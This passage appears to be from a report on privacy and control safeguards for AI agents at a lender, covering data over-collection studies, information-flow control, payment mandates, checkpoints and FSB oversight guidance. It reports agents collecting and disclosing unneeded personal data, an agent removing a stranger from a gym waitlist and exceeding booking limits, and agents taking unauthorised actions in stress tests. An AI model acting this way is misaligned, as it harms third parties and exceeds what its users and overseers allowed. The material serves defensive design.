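| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 28% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 7% |

Models that completed more tasks generally acquired more unneeded data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. GPT-5.1 was an exception, completing almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 while acquiring less than half as much unneeded data. A capable agent therefore does not have to acquire so much unneeded data.

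These percentages don't predict how often a working agent would overreach, because the researchers built each case around a particular temptation. All ten models also date from 2025 or earlier. But once unneeded data is in an agent's context, the agent may disclose it. After each task, the researchers took away the agent's tools and asked a follow-up question aimed at the sensitive detail. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed the detail in about 88% of the cases where it had acquired unneeded data, and GPT-5.1 did so in 79%.

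Telling the agent to respect privacy helps, but not enough. Zhang and colleagues' standard prompt contained no privacy instruction. When they added one for five of the models, GPT-5.1's rate of excess fell from 21% to 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48% to 36%. The rate stayed above half its original level for all five models.

Marking data as confidential was even less reliable. Five of the ten models disclosed the sensitive detail at least three percentage points more often in cases with a confidentiality marker, and only three disclosed it at least three points less often. The researchers suggest that the marker draws the model's attention to the content. However, they compared marked cases with different, unmarked ones, so the cases themselves may explain some of the difference. Either way, a lender should treat a "confidential" marker as a label meant for people and use software to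 block the agent's access to the data.

### Tools that return more than the task needs

Sometimes an agent requests one fact and the tool returns a whole file. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent called Pokee to extract the payment date from a transaction log and email it to an auditor. The tool that reads the log returns the full record, and the model passes all of it to the email tool, so the auditor receives the card number and its security code along with the date.

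The researchers define the over-exposed data as follows:

over-exposed data = data sent − (data the user meant to send + data the task needs)

They count only data the agent retrieved from the original source. In the example, the user meant to send the date and the task needed nothing more, so everything else in the email is over-exposed.

To find out how common this is, Lin and colleagues built a test environment from 6,675 real tools. Their software, AgentRaft, maps the chains of tools that can pass data to one another, writes a request meant to trigger each chain, and tracks what data reaches the end. A panel of language models then judges which data the task required. They found over-exposure in 57% of the possible chains, and 65% of all the data fields sent were unnecessary. Because the test was designed to find leaks, these figures don't measure how often leaks occur in ordinary use,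 which depends on how often people use the leaky chains. The language models can also be wrong about which data a task needs.

The method is useful even if the percentages are uncertain. AgentRaft found about 99% of the leaking chains within 150 requests, while random testing found fewer than 20% after 300. A lender with a dozen tools could do much the same by hand. It would list every route from a tool that reads data to one that sends it, request a single field through each, and inspect what comes out.

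### Harmless answers that reveal a salary

An agent can also disclose a fact that appears in none of its answers. Suppose a company lets an agent report average pay but not individual salaries. The agent reports that the 20 people in a department earn 50,000 on average. Later, while looking into pay by length of service, it reports that the 19 who have been there longest earn 49,500 on average. Anyone who knows who the newest employee is can now calculate that person's pay:

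20 × 50,000 − 19 × 49,500 = 1,000,000 − 940,500 = 59,500

A rule that every average must cover at least ten people would allow both answers. It would not help much either if the agent rounded each average to the nearest 100, because the calculation would still give the salary to within 1,950.

A human analyst could make the same mistake, but a self-directed agent is more likely to, because it breaks a question into many smaller ones and tries again when an answer is unsatisfying. It may run hundreds of queries in an afternoon, and each one can pass a check applied to single queries. The AEPD warns that attackers can exploit this by asking a series of innocent questions and combining the answers. The agent can also disclose the same information without an attacker, by putting both averages in one report.

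### The privacy budget

Differential privacy limits what a set of answers can reveal about any one person. Software adds random noise to each answer, so that any given answer is almost as likely with that person's record in the data as without it. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how close the two probabilities must be:

P(answer with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without the record)

If ε is 0.1, adding or removing a person's record can make any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. An observer therefore learns very little about that person from the answer.

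Repeated queries weaken the protection. An agent that asks the same question 200 times and averages the replies reduces the noise by a factor of about 14 (√200). The epsilons add up, so 200 queries at 0.1 each can total as much as 20. An answer could then be up to e^20, or about 485 million, times more likely with the record than without it, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing. More refined formulas lower the total to about 9 if the company accepts a very small chance that the limit fails, but the ratio could still be in the thousands.

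A privacy budget is a cap on that total. With a budget of 1, the company's database would answer ten queries at 0.1 each and refuse the eleventh. The database must count queries from every session and every agent, or an agent could get a new budget by starting a new conversation. Lahjouji and Colaco describe tracking the budget across an agent's many steps as an open problem.

The noise can also make answers useless for small groups. If nobody earns more than 100,000, one person can change the pay total by up to that amount, and the standard method at ε = 0.1 adds noise with an average size of 100,000 ÷ 0.1, or 1 million. That equals the total pay of the 20-person department. For a workforce of 10,000, the same noise would shift average pay by only about 100. Differential privacy could let the refund agent study trends across all customers, but it can't help the agent decide one customer's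 refund, which requires her exact record.

### Narrow and temporary access

Least privilege means giving the agent only the data and powers that the task in hand needs. For a refund, it could work like this:

1. When a request arrives, the lender's case system identifies the customer and the disputed fee.
2. It opens a restricted view of the database that contains only her fee entries, related payments and the status of her account on file.
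3. The agent's query tool accepts only the fields in that view and has no option to request all fields.
4. If the agent asks for anything else, the tool refuses and records the attempt. If the case really needs more data, a clerk takes over.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that the workflow's owner set these limits with a privacy reviewer or someone who knows the field. The agent should not be involved. A clerk could review 100 closed cases and check whether each data field was needed to reach the correct decision. Relying on the model alone to follow an access policy would be riskier, since the benchmarks that Lahjouji and Colaco reviewed show that even strong models handle conflicting permissions poorly.

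The agent's access can also be limited in time. Instead of a permanent password, the agent gets a token, a temporary digital key, from an access service when the case opens. The token lets it read that one customer's view for ten minutes, and a separate token permits a single payment. Both expire when the case closes, so a thief who finds an old token in a log cannot use it. The AEPD suggests one-time tokens for outside services and advises organisations to find and delete credentials left in an agent's memory. The time limit is of little use without the narrow view, because at one record a second, an agent with access to every customer could copy 600 records in ten minutes.

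### Masking and synthetic data

Masking hides or replaces details before the agent sees them. The lender's software could replace the customer's name with a case number and her bank account number with the label "account on file". The agent would then request a €30 payment to "account on file", and the payment system would look up the real number. The agent couldn't put her account number in an email because it would never have had it. Software can also make a detail less exact, for example by giving the month of a payment instead of the day.

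Masked data may still identify people, as in the earlier case of the agent that removed names from medical records but left ages and postcodes. Masking can also remove a fact the agent needs to decide the case. If the software gives only the month of each payment, the agent can't tell whether two late fees relate to the same missed payment. Lahjouji and Colaco see this as a common limit of such methods, since changing the data enough to protect it may also leave the agent unable to do the task.

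Synthetic data consists of invented records that resemble real ones. Developers can use it to build the refund agent and correct obvious faults without opening any customer's file. The agent still needs real records to decide real refunds. The lender's final test also needs real cases, because a synthetic set may leave out the unusual combinations that cause trouble, such as a closed joint account with two similar fees. Synthetic records may copy real ones too closely, so the lender should check for near-matches before sharing them.

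### Memory, and deleting from it

The simplest way to limit an agent's memory is to save nothing by default. When the agent needs notes, the AEPD recommends separating them by purpose, case or user, setting a deletion date, and switching off long-term storage for risky subtasks. The refund agent could keep its working notes in the customer's case file and lose access to them when the case closes. Any lesson it proposes for later cases should contain no personal details, and a clerk can check for them when reading the week's proposed changes.

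Deleting data is harder because it spreads. Suppose the customer has a right to have the note about her illness erased. The lender can delete it from her file, but the agent may have summarised it in memory, indexed it for search and used it to write a new instruction. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control in their survey that deletes or revokes data already written to an agent's memory or index.

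The lender can make deletion manageable by recording which cases each lesson came from. When it has to erase a case, it can remove the lessons that depended on that case and rebuild the agent's memory from the rest. It must also remove the same material from the saved versions it keeps for rollback, or restoring an earlier version would bring back the deleted data.

Logs raise the same problem, since a complete log is as useful to a thief as to an auditor. The AEPD suggests that shared components, such as a language model that serves several departments, record the origin and type of each request but not its content. The department responsible for the task then keeps the detailed record under its own retention rules.

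### Following the data after access

Least privilege limits which data an agent can open, but not where it can send data it legitimately needs. Information-flow control adds that limit by labelling data by sensitivity and blocking any action that would send it somewhere its label does not allow. Many systems also label data by trustworthiness, so that text from a stranger cannot trigger an important action.

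In the refund agent's case, the ledger entry arrives labelled "confidential, trusted" and the customer's letter "confidential, untrusted". Once the agent has read both, software gives the agent's whole working context the stricter value of each label, which is "confidential, untrusted". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet tell which inputs shaped a given sentence from a language model, so the software must apply the labels of all the inputs to the output.

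Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with that tool's rules. *SPA* (2026) describes how a research system called FIDES checks both the label on the agent's context and the labels on the values it is about to pass to the tool. If the agent tries to email the ledger entry to an address outside the lender, the software blocks the call because the entry is confidential. If it tries to pay a refund, the software blocks that too, because an untrusted letter has influenced the context, so in this simple form the control would stop every refund.

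*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a way round this that uses two models. The planning model never reads the letter. It asks an isolated model, which has no tools, to extract the date of the disputed fee, then passes the date to ordinary code without seeing it. The code uses the date to look for two matching fees on the ledger. The payment can go ahead because the amount and the destination account come from the lender's records. A letter containing hidden instructions could at worst cause the isolated model to report a wrong date.

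### Does it stop combined leaks, and at what cost?

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to anyone who can adopt only one advanced mechanism. They conclude that it is the only mechanism they surveyed that addresses both of the risks that existing controls cover least. These risks are combined leakage, in which several permitted answers together reveal something that none reveals alone, and inference, in which someone deduces a fact that the agent never stated.

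The paper's own comparison of mechanisms supports a weaker claim, that information-flow control is the only one to cover both risks fully. Several others, including differential privacy and human oversight, get at least partial credit for both. The paper also rates information-flow control as "emerging" rather than mature, and its ratings generally assume someone who is curious about the data but follows the rules, not an attacker who has taken over part of the system.

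In the pay example, both averages come from confidential salaries, so strict labels would block them along with every other pay statistic. If the company makes an exception for averages over at least ten people, the labels let both through, and a recipient can use them to work out the newest employee's salary. The labels show where each number came from but not how much it reveals when combined with earlier ones. To catch the leak, the company would also have to track past answers, as a privacy budget does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses labels that would estimate how much information an output carries, which might eventually combine the two approaches. Even these labels could not account for what a recipient already knows from other sources.

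Information-flow control is much stronger against leaks like the card number in Pokee's email. If the card number is labeled as barred from leaving the company, the software will block the email regardless of why the model included the number. A lender has good reason to adopt information-flow control to prevent such leaks, but should not expect it to solve the pay problem.

Limiting the data an agent can reach and disclose prevents it from finishing some tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that cautious rules can block legitimate work, such as following instructions in an outside document or releasing selected sensitive information. A person can authorise those exceptions, but this means more interruptions. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the designers of FIDES tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with attacks, and reported "a modest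 loss in utility". *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss grows with the number of tool calls in a task. That study models the loss as the share of tool calls that involve a high-sensitivity label, not the share of tasks left undone.

A lender can't estimate from either result how many of its refunds would go unfinished, but it can measure this by running the labelling rules on the 3,000 test cases and counting those that end in a block. If 5% of cases were blocked, clerks would have to handle 500 requests a month themselves, which would take 25 hours at three minutes each.

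### Applying the "Rule of 2"

The AEPD's "Rule of 2", the minimum check mentioned earlier, began as a rule for browser software. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapted it for agents, and the AEPD included a version in its February 2026 guidance. An agent that combines uncontrolled input, sensitive data and automatic action can read a stranger's hidden instruction, collect private data and send it away before anyone notices. Removing any one of the three elements breaks the sequence.

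Summaries of the AEPD's rule differ in strictness. Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, takes it to mean that a system should never combine all three. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* calls the combination unacceptable "without corresponding safeguards". The main safeguard is human approval, which narrows the difference because an action that waits for approval is no longer automatic. Meta similarly allows an agent to have all three if a person or another reliable check supervises it.

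The refund agent as first described has all three. It reads letters that anyone could have written, opens account records, and makes payments. The lender could remove one element in any of these ways:

| What the lender removes | How | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | A clerk approves every refund | 400 hours a month for 8,000 small refunds |
| Sensitive data | The agent sees letters but no account records | It can't check whether the lender owes the money |
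| Uncontrolled input | An isolated model reduces each letter to a fee date and a reason from a fixed list | Unusual letters go to a clerk |

The last option suits small refunds best. The agent that issues the refund never sees the customer's own words, and the payment system accepts only an account the lender already has on file. Customers can still lie about a fee, but the ledger will show whether the lender charged it twice. Under the AEPD's version, an agent that combines sensitive data with automatic action also needs guarantees that its information is secure and has not been tampered with. The lender must therefore protect the ledger and the agent's memory from unauthorised changes.

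The nightly revision needs its own check. The AEPD counts changing an agent's long-term memory as an automatic action. If the agent learns from customers' letters and records and then rewrites its instructions unsupervised, it combines all three elements, even if it makes no payments that night. A clerk's approval before each weekly release removes the automatic element. Meta applies its rule to a single session because it assumes that a new session starts with an empty context. That assumption is wrong if the agent's memory carries a stranger's text from one session to the next.

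An agent can pass Meta's check and still be unsafe. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions. Human approval can also fail if the person approves a message without noticing what it contains. The email to the auditor would pass the check if the user's transaction log was trustworthy, because the agent would then combine only access to private data and the ability to send messages. The auditor would still receive the card number unless the log tool returned only the date or something checked the email before it was sent.

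## Checking each action before it takes effect

A checkpoint is a control outside the agent that allows, blocks or escalates a proposed action before it takes effect. A checkpoint on outgoing email could have checked the message to the auditor against a list of permitted fields, found the card number and blocked the email. The model would still have made the mistake, but the card number would have stayed inside the company.

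### A gym that checked bookings but not cancellations

An incident at a Melbourne gym shows what can happen without such a control. ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that a man named Andrew had asked his personal agent to book him fitness classes. The agent was OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. Within minutes, the agent had found a way to book classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed, Schneier writes in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026).

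Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had already removed the person in first place while testing the system, which moved Andrew up to third. When he told it to undo this, it answered, "I can't add them back," according to messages quoted by Cyber Daily.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, though the agent stole no password. Men's Fitness explains that the booking software checked for permission when someone made a reservation or joined a waiting list, but apparently not when someone cancelled. The agent could therefore remove a stranger without permission but probably needed permission to put the stranger back, so the working check may have made the damage permanent.

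The story is based on Andrew's account and the agent's messages. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a notice about it the next day, but the notice relied on the ABC's report and doesn't independently confirm the details. The notice describes an agent that achieved what the user asked for in a way he had not explicitly approved.

### Written limits and enforced limits

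A check in the booking system would have blocked the cancellation however the model interpreted its instructions. Andrew could also have told his agent to leave other people's bookings alone. That might have worked, but only if the model had applied that rule to an action it had labelled a test.

The refund agent's lender can likewise write a limit into the agent's instructions or enforce it in the payment system. Suppose the instructions include "never refund more than €50". The model reads this line along with the customer's letter, the account history and its saved lessons, and it usually complies. But it might pay €80 if a lesson about loyal customers seems to justify an exception. A careless nightly revision could also remove the line. If the payment system itself rejects anything above €50, the agent will get an error message each time it requests more.

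Financial firms often have limits of the weaker kind without realising it. SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a commentary on the gym case, gives the example of a brokerage whose order limits appear on the customer's screen but not on the server that accepts the orders. Most customers never discover this because they only use the screen. An agent sends its requests directly to the application programming interface (API), which programs use to give each other commands, and may try hundreds of variations in a few minutes.

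The same commentary reports that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. These were stress tests, so the figure doesn't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, but it is still a good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

Written limits are still useful because an agent that knows about the €50 limit can send an €80 case straight to a clerk instead of trying to pay it and failing. Enforced limits cover only the actions somebody thought to check. The gym enforced a rule on only two actions out of three. At the lender, a rule that refunds may go only to the account on file is useless if the agent can also change that account. Whoever sets the limits should list every command the agent's login can give, including those it has no reason to use, and remove or check each one.

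### Singapore's SAFR framework

The fullest published design for such checks in finance is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means the moment an agent tries to act, as opposed to earlier testing or later audits. According to Boksic's *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (2026), MAS wrote it with eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Boksic was writing for Treblle, which sells software that SAFR's users might need, so his argument for buying that software deserves some caution.

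SAFR is an industry white paper, and banks have no duty to follow it. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is not regulatory guidance or a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate either. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, because MAS's earlier voluntary frameworks came to shape its conversations with the firms it supervises. This is a law firm's prediction, but the pattern it cites makes it plausible.

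According to the paper, banks check a model before they deploy it and audit the results afterwards, but nobody checks its actions as it takes them. When an agent does refer something to a person, it typically sends an email alert or flags it on a dashboard, with no deadline and no record of what the person decided.

To close the gap, SAFR has the agent submit a "governance envelope" before each action, a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The envelope includes a trace of the tools the agent called, the data it retrieved and the checks it made. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the four components the envelope then goes through.

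**Agent identity.** Software first matches the request to an agent in the institution's register. If a refund agent and a developer's test program share a login, this step fails because the institution can't tell which of them sent the request.

The institution's **controls repository** holds the limits set by law, company policy, product terms and the user's own mandate. Some controls are exact, such as checks on whether the agent may make this type of payment and whether the payment would exceed a limit. Others are specific to AI and often give only a probability, such as checks on whether the evidence is good enough to support the action.

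The **disposition engine** applies the rules and selects one of four outcomes: deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which means letting it go ahead but flagging it for monitoring. Five factors determine how strict the engine should be: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The first three closely resemble the factors the lender used to grade its tasks. The last requires a record of normal behaviour, so a newly installed checkpoint can't assess it well. The institution has to set the thresholds.

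**Audit log.** The log stores the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome, the reason for it and the time each stage took. Software can add entries but not alter them, and any tampering leaves a trace. SAFR calls for this record to be independent of anyone with an interest in how events look afterwards, which rules out a log the agent writes about itself.

The envelope is the weakest part of the design, because the agent fills it in. An agent that misread the ledger will cite its misreading as evidence. SAFR acknowledges that a trace can be consistent and still be false. Boksic sensibly suggests comparing the trace with a separate record of the requests the agent sent. For a refund, the checkpoint can also look up the fee directly.

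Institutions can install SAFR in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. They can build the agent to produce an envelope before each action, or they can put a gateway in front of their systems to intercept requests from agents they already have. A gateway is harder for an agent to skip because every request has to pass through it, but it receives only the request, which may not include the reason for the action. A lender could sensibly use both and block any request that arrives without an envelope.

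In one published case study, on payments and corporate treasury (the management of a company's cash), agents carry out routine transactions by themselves within a mandate fixed in advance. In its summary, Rajah & Tann Asia credits this arrangement with greater efficiency but doesn't say how many payments the checkpoint blocked, escalated or wrongly let through. The case therefore shows that firms can adapt SAFR to real payment work, but not how many mistakes it prevents. MAS has released a free reference version of the software, so other firms can now test it themselves, as Tan reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026).

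A checkpoint built from rules finds only the problems that the rule writers anticipated, whereas a person reviewing a transaction may notice something odd that no rule mentions. Charltons Quantum is therefore too generous in comparing a checkpoint to "four-eyes approval", the rule that a second person must agree to a transaction, performed at machine speed. A checkpoint is better, however, at applying the same limit 10,000 times, because people get tired.

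### Limits on payments

A limit on each payment is the simplest control, and some banks already offer it for agents. Meow, for instance, lets business customers run accounts through an AI agent with a limit per transaction, according to Zeltser's *Trust Boundary of SaaS Will Include Customers' AI Agents*. With a limit of €50 but no daily ceiling, a faulty instruction that triggers 1,000 refunds in a morning could still cost the lender €50,000.

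The lender's 8,000 small refunds come to about €240,000 a month, or €8,000 a day. A daily limit of €10,000 would allow for busy days and cut the maximum loss from that faulty instruction to a fifth. Once the agent reaches the limit, valid refunds also have to wait, so someone should get a warning well before then.

The lender can also set a more precise limit of one refund per fee. If the payment system accepts a refund request but its reply gets lost, the agent sees an error and may well send the money again. A rule tied to the fee's reference number blocks the second payment, even though it is below €50 and well within the day's total.

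Companies have long separated duties so that no employee can create a supplier, approve its invoice and release the money, because one dishonest or careless person could then do all the damage. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* warns that an agent with all three powers undoes this protection. The remedy is to let the agent request payments but have systems or people it can't control approve and execute them. Dividing the work among three agents doesn't separate the duties if they share a login.

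Each approval must also apply to one exact payment. If a clerk approves "the refund for this customer" and the agent then fills in the amount and the account, the clerk hasn't checked how much will be paid or where it will go. PYMNTS reports that finance chiefs are tying each approval to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that the agent can't alter the payment afterwards.

A digital signature can ensure that an approval works only for the exact payment that was approved. The approving system uses a secret key to calculate a code from the payment details, and the payment system checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes €30 to €300, or one digit of the account number, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. The signed details should include an expiry time and a unique reference, because otherwise someone could use a valid approval twice.

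### Signed mandates for customers' agents

The lender knows its own agent, but when a customer's agent logs in, a bank can't tell whether the customer sent it or what the customer told it to do. Customers who hand over their passwords make this worse, because the agent can then do everything they can. On 19 November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised against sharing passwords with agents (The Straits Times, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*).

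Alternatively, the customer can sign a mandate that states what the agent may do, such as "one taxi to the airport on Friday, for no more than €60", and the agent presents it when it pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol works this way. In 2025, the card networks Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes, called Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay respectively.

Mastercard has described a live payment in Singapore with the banks DBS and UOB, in which an agent booked a ride to Changi Airport. The agent used a tokenised credential, which stands in for the card number, so a thief who copied it would not have had the number itself. The customer confirmed their identity with a passkey, a digital key that replaces a password.

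These methods can show that the right customer authorised an agent, but not that the agent chose well. A booking for the wrong terminal would still carry a valid signature. In 2025, payments adviser Neira Jones argued that tokens and biometric checks don't yet make agents' payments as explainable or auditable as regulators increasingly expect, according to Biometric Update's *AI agents offer rewards for financial services*. A signed mandate partly addresses her criticism, because an auditor can compare it with what the agent bought.

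The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted customers' agents, and that DBS, OCBC and UOB have raised concerns about them. DBS and UOB can have these concerns and still take part in Mastercard's scheme, because a credential for a card payment gives an agent far less power than a login to the whole account.

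MAS wants to replace such blocks with a "know your agent" protocol. A bank would use it to learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what it may do and how reliable it is, and would then set its terms. Nobody has settled who pays when an agent exceeds its mandate. American Express committed in April 2026 to cover purchases that agents initiate, while some banks are rewriting their user agreements to make customers responsible. Until this is settled, a household should check who is liable under its own terms before it connects an agent to its money.

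### One refund, from request to payment

The lender can use a mandate for its refund agent too, though it doesn't need a card network's scheme because the agent pays out the lender's own money. The manager responsible for refunds signs a mandate that lets the agent request refunds of late fees, up to €50 each and €10,000 a day, to the account on file. The agent can't edit the mandate.

A customer complains that the lender charged a €30 late fee twice for one missed payment. Her refund then goes through these steps:

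1. The agent finds both fees and submits an envelope. It asks to refund one of them to the account on file, gives the duplicate charge as the reason, and cites the two ledger entries.
2. The checkpoint confirms that the request comes from the registered refund agent, in the version the lender last released, and concerns a case that is open.
3. It looks up the ledger itself. Both fees relate to the same missed payment, the lender has not refunded either, and the amount matches.
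4. It compares the request with the mandate. The payment is below €50 and the day's total so far is €6,200.
5. It approves the refund and signs the amount, the account, the fee's reference number and an expiry time ten minutes away.
6. The payment system, which alone can move money, checks the signature, marks the fee as refunded and sends €30.
7. The log records every step, including the rules that the checkpoint applied.

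This takes a few seconds and involves no clerk. Small differences in the request would change the outcome:

| What is different | Outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters an account number from an old letter | Deny | The mandate covers only the account on file |
| The fee is €400 | Escalate | It exceeds the limit for one payment |
| The account on file changed yesterday | Escalate | Someone may have taken over the customer's account |
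| The lender introduced this type of fee last week | Observe | The payment is within limits but unusual |
| The agent repeats the request after an error | Deny | The lender has already refunded the fee |

Escalated cases need a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody replies. For payments, the safe rule is to hold the money and pass the case to another clerk. The same applies if the checkpoint itself fails, because a refund that arrives a day late is a smaller problem than a day of unchecked payments.

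Some wrong refunds would still get through. Suppose a clerk had already settled the complaint by telephone with a €30 goodwill credit and recorded it only in a written note. The ledger would still show two fees and no refund, so the new refund would pass every rule and the lender would pay twice. Catching this error requires reading and understanding the note.

### Automated reviewers and false alarms

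An automated reviewer is itself a model, so it can check things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a letter answers the customer's complaint or whether the stated reason fits the evidence. Forrester describes a commercial example for shopping agents, Ant International's Antom Shield, which compares a purchase with what the user authorised and flags a different product or price before the payment completes.

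Reviewers miss some bad actions and flag some good ones. Suppose the refund agent proposes 10,000 actions in a month, 100 of them bad, and the reviewer catches 95% of the bad actions and flags 2% of the good ones. It catches 95 bad actions, misses five, and flags 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The lender gets 293 alarms, and only 95 of them, or 32%, are for bad actions.

Someone who hears that the reviewer is "95% accurate" might expect nearly every alarm to be real. But good actions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good ones produces more alarms than all the bad ones together. The share of real alarms therefore depends heavily on how often the agent misbehaves:

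| Bad actions in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 190 | 71% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 200 | 9% |

As the agent improves, a larger share of the reviewer's alarms are false. If the lender cuts bad actions from 100 to 20, the clerks still have about 219 alarms to read, and more than nine in ten are false. A clerk who has dismissed ten false alarms in a row may well dismiss the eleventh alarm without reading it.

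Even so, the reviewer in the original example saves a lot of time. Checking its 293 alarms at three minutes each takes under 15 hours, compared with 500 hours to check every action. Only five of the 9,707 actions it lets through are bad, a rate of about 0.05%. If the lender blocked every flagged action automatically, 198 correct actions a month would fail, so a flag should usually send the case to a clerk.

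The lender can often adjust how readily the reviewer raises an alarm. Suppose a less sensitive setting catches 80% of bad actions and flags 0.5% of good ones. It produces about 130 alarms, of which 62% are real. The clerks would probably prefer this setting, but it misses 20 bad actions instead of five. The more sensitive setting takes about eight more hours of clerks' time, which costs €164 at €20 an hour, and catches 15 more bad actions, at about €11 each. That is worth paying to stop a wrong €30 refund, and clearly worth paying to stop one customer's records from being sent to another. The lender could use a different setting for each type of action.

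It makes sense to run the exact rules first. A rule that compares two account numbers gives the same answer every time, so there is no reason to have a model judge whether they match. The reviewer then judges the actions that the rules allow. It should be able to add restrictions but not remove them, so it should not be able to approve a payment that a rule has denied. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may share its errors and so miss the bad actions that the agent is most likely to propose.

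The lender can easily count the reviewer's false alarms, because clerks read every alarm, but the bad actions that the reviewer misses are hard to find. If a clerk reworks 300 of the actions that the reviewer let through, there is only about a 14% chance that the sample contains even one of the five bad ones. The lender therefore needs a set of known bad actions to run past the reviewer in a test copy of its systems. If the reviewer catches 95 out of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 89% and 98%. The set should consist of mistakes that the agent has really made, because a reviewer that spots a €5,000 refund may miss a plausible one of €30.

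A single accuracy figure from a supplier is not enough for the lender to evaluate a reviewer. A reviewer that never raised an alarm would judge 99% of these 10,000 actions correctly but miss all 100 bad ones. The lender should ask for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, find out what kinds of action the supplier measured them on, and repeat the measurement on its own refunds.

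## Asking a person to approve

When a checkpoint escalates a refund, a clerk has to approve or refuse it. Asking a person protects customers only if that person can spot a mistake and is willing to refuse. The automated reviewer in the earlier example caught 95 of 100 bad actions and passed them to clerks, but if the clerks recognise only 60% of those as bad, the lender stops 57 of the 100.

### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

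The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international standard-setter, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. It recommends 12 voluntary practices to financial institutions, and the tenth concerns human oversight. In the draft, the FSB calls oversight meaningful when the people doing it have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It lists six common forms, all of which the lender could use:

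| Form of oversight | What people do | Use at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | A clerk decides each refusal |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts raised by AI | A clerk reads the cases an automated reviewer flags |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A clerk takes over when the agent reports low confidence |
| Human-in-command | Set the limits and the degree of autonomy | The refunds manager signs the agent's mandate |
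| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | The manager suspends payments and clerks take over |
| Contestability | Hear appeals | A customer asks a clerk to reconsider |

The FSB suggests that a person approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. For agents that handle money, it suggests human approval or dual authorisation (approval by two people) for transactions above a certain value. It also suggests keeping agents away from payment systems so that a person has to carry out the transaction. Read literally, this would require a clerk to make every €30 refund, whereas the lender's checkpoint lets separate software release the money. The FSB describes its practices as a menu, so the lender may choose differently but should record why it considers the software safe enough for small refunds.

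In the draft, the FSB also wants the people who monitor a system after launch to be different from those who built it, and wants firms to check whether their oversight works. It says firms should investigate reviewers who consistently approve what an agent recommends, which it calls rubber-stamping, and patterns of overrides that suggest the agent is pursuing the wrong goals. The draft's section on human oversight gives no figures for how many errors reviewers catch, so a firm that follows it still has to measure this.

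### Why agents stopped being "synthetic employees"

The June draft advised firms with growing numbers of agents to adapt their human resources controls and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* took this to mean managing each agent's identity, its access rights and who is responsible for it. All three are sensible, and a firm can do them without treating the agent as an employee.

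The FSB dropped the phrase in October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB tells firms in the final text to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, and to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB said it strengthened its advice on agents because of feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial institutions, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

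A good record is weaker grounds for trusting an AI agent than for trusting a clerk. A manager who has watched a new clerk handle 100 refunds correctly can reasonably check fewer of the next 100, because the clerk will probably behave much the same way. An agent with the same record may fail when a customer words the same complaint differently. It can also change after its trial. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. Risk-based triggers address this by basing the need for approval on the action, regardless of the agent's record.

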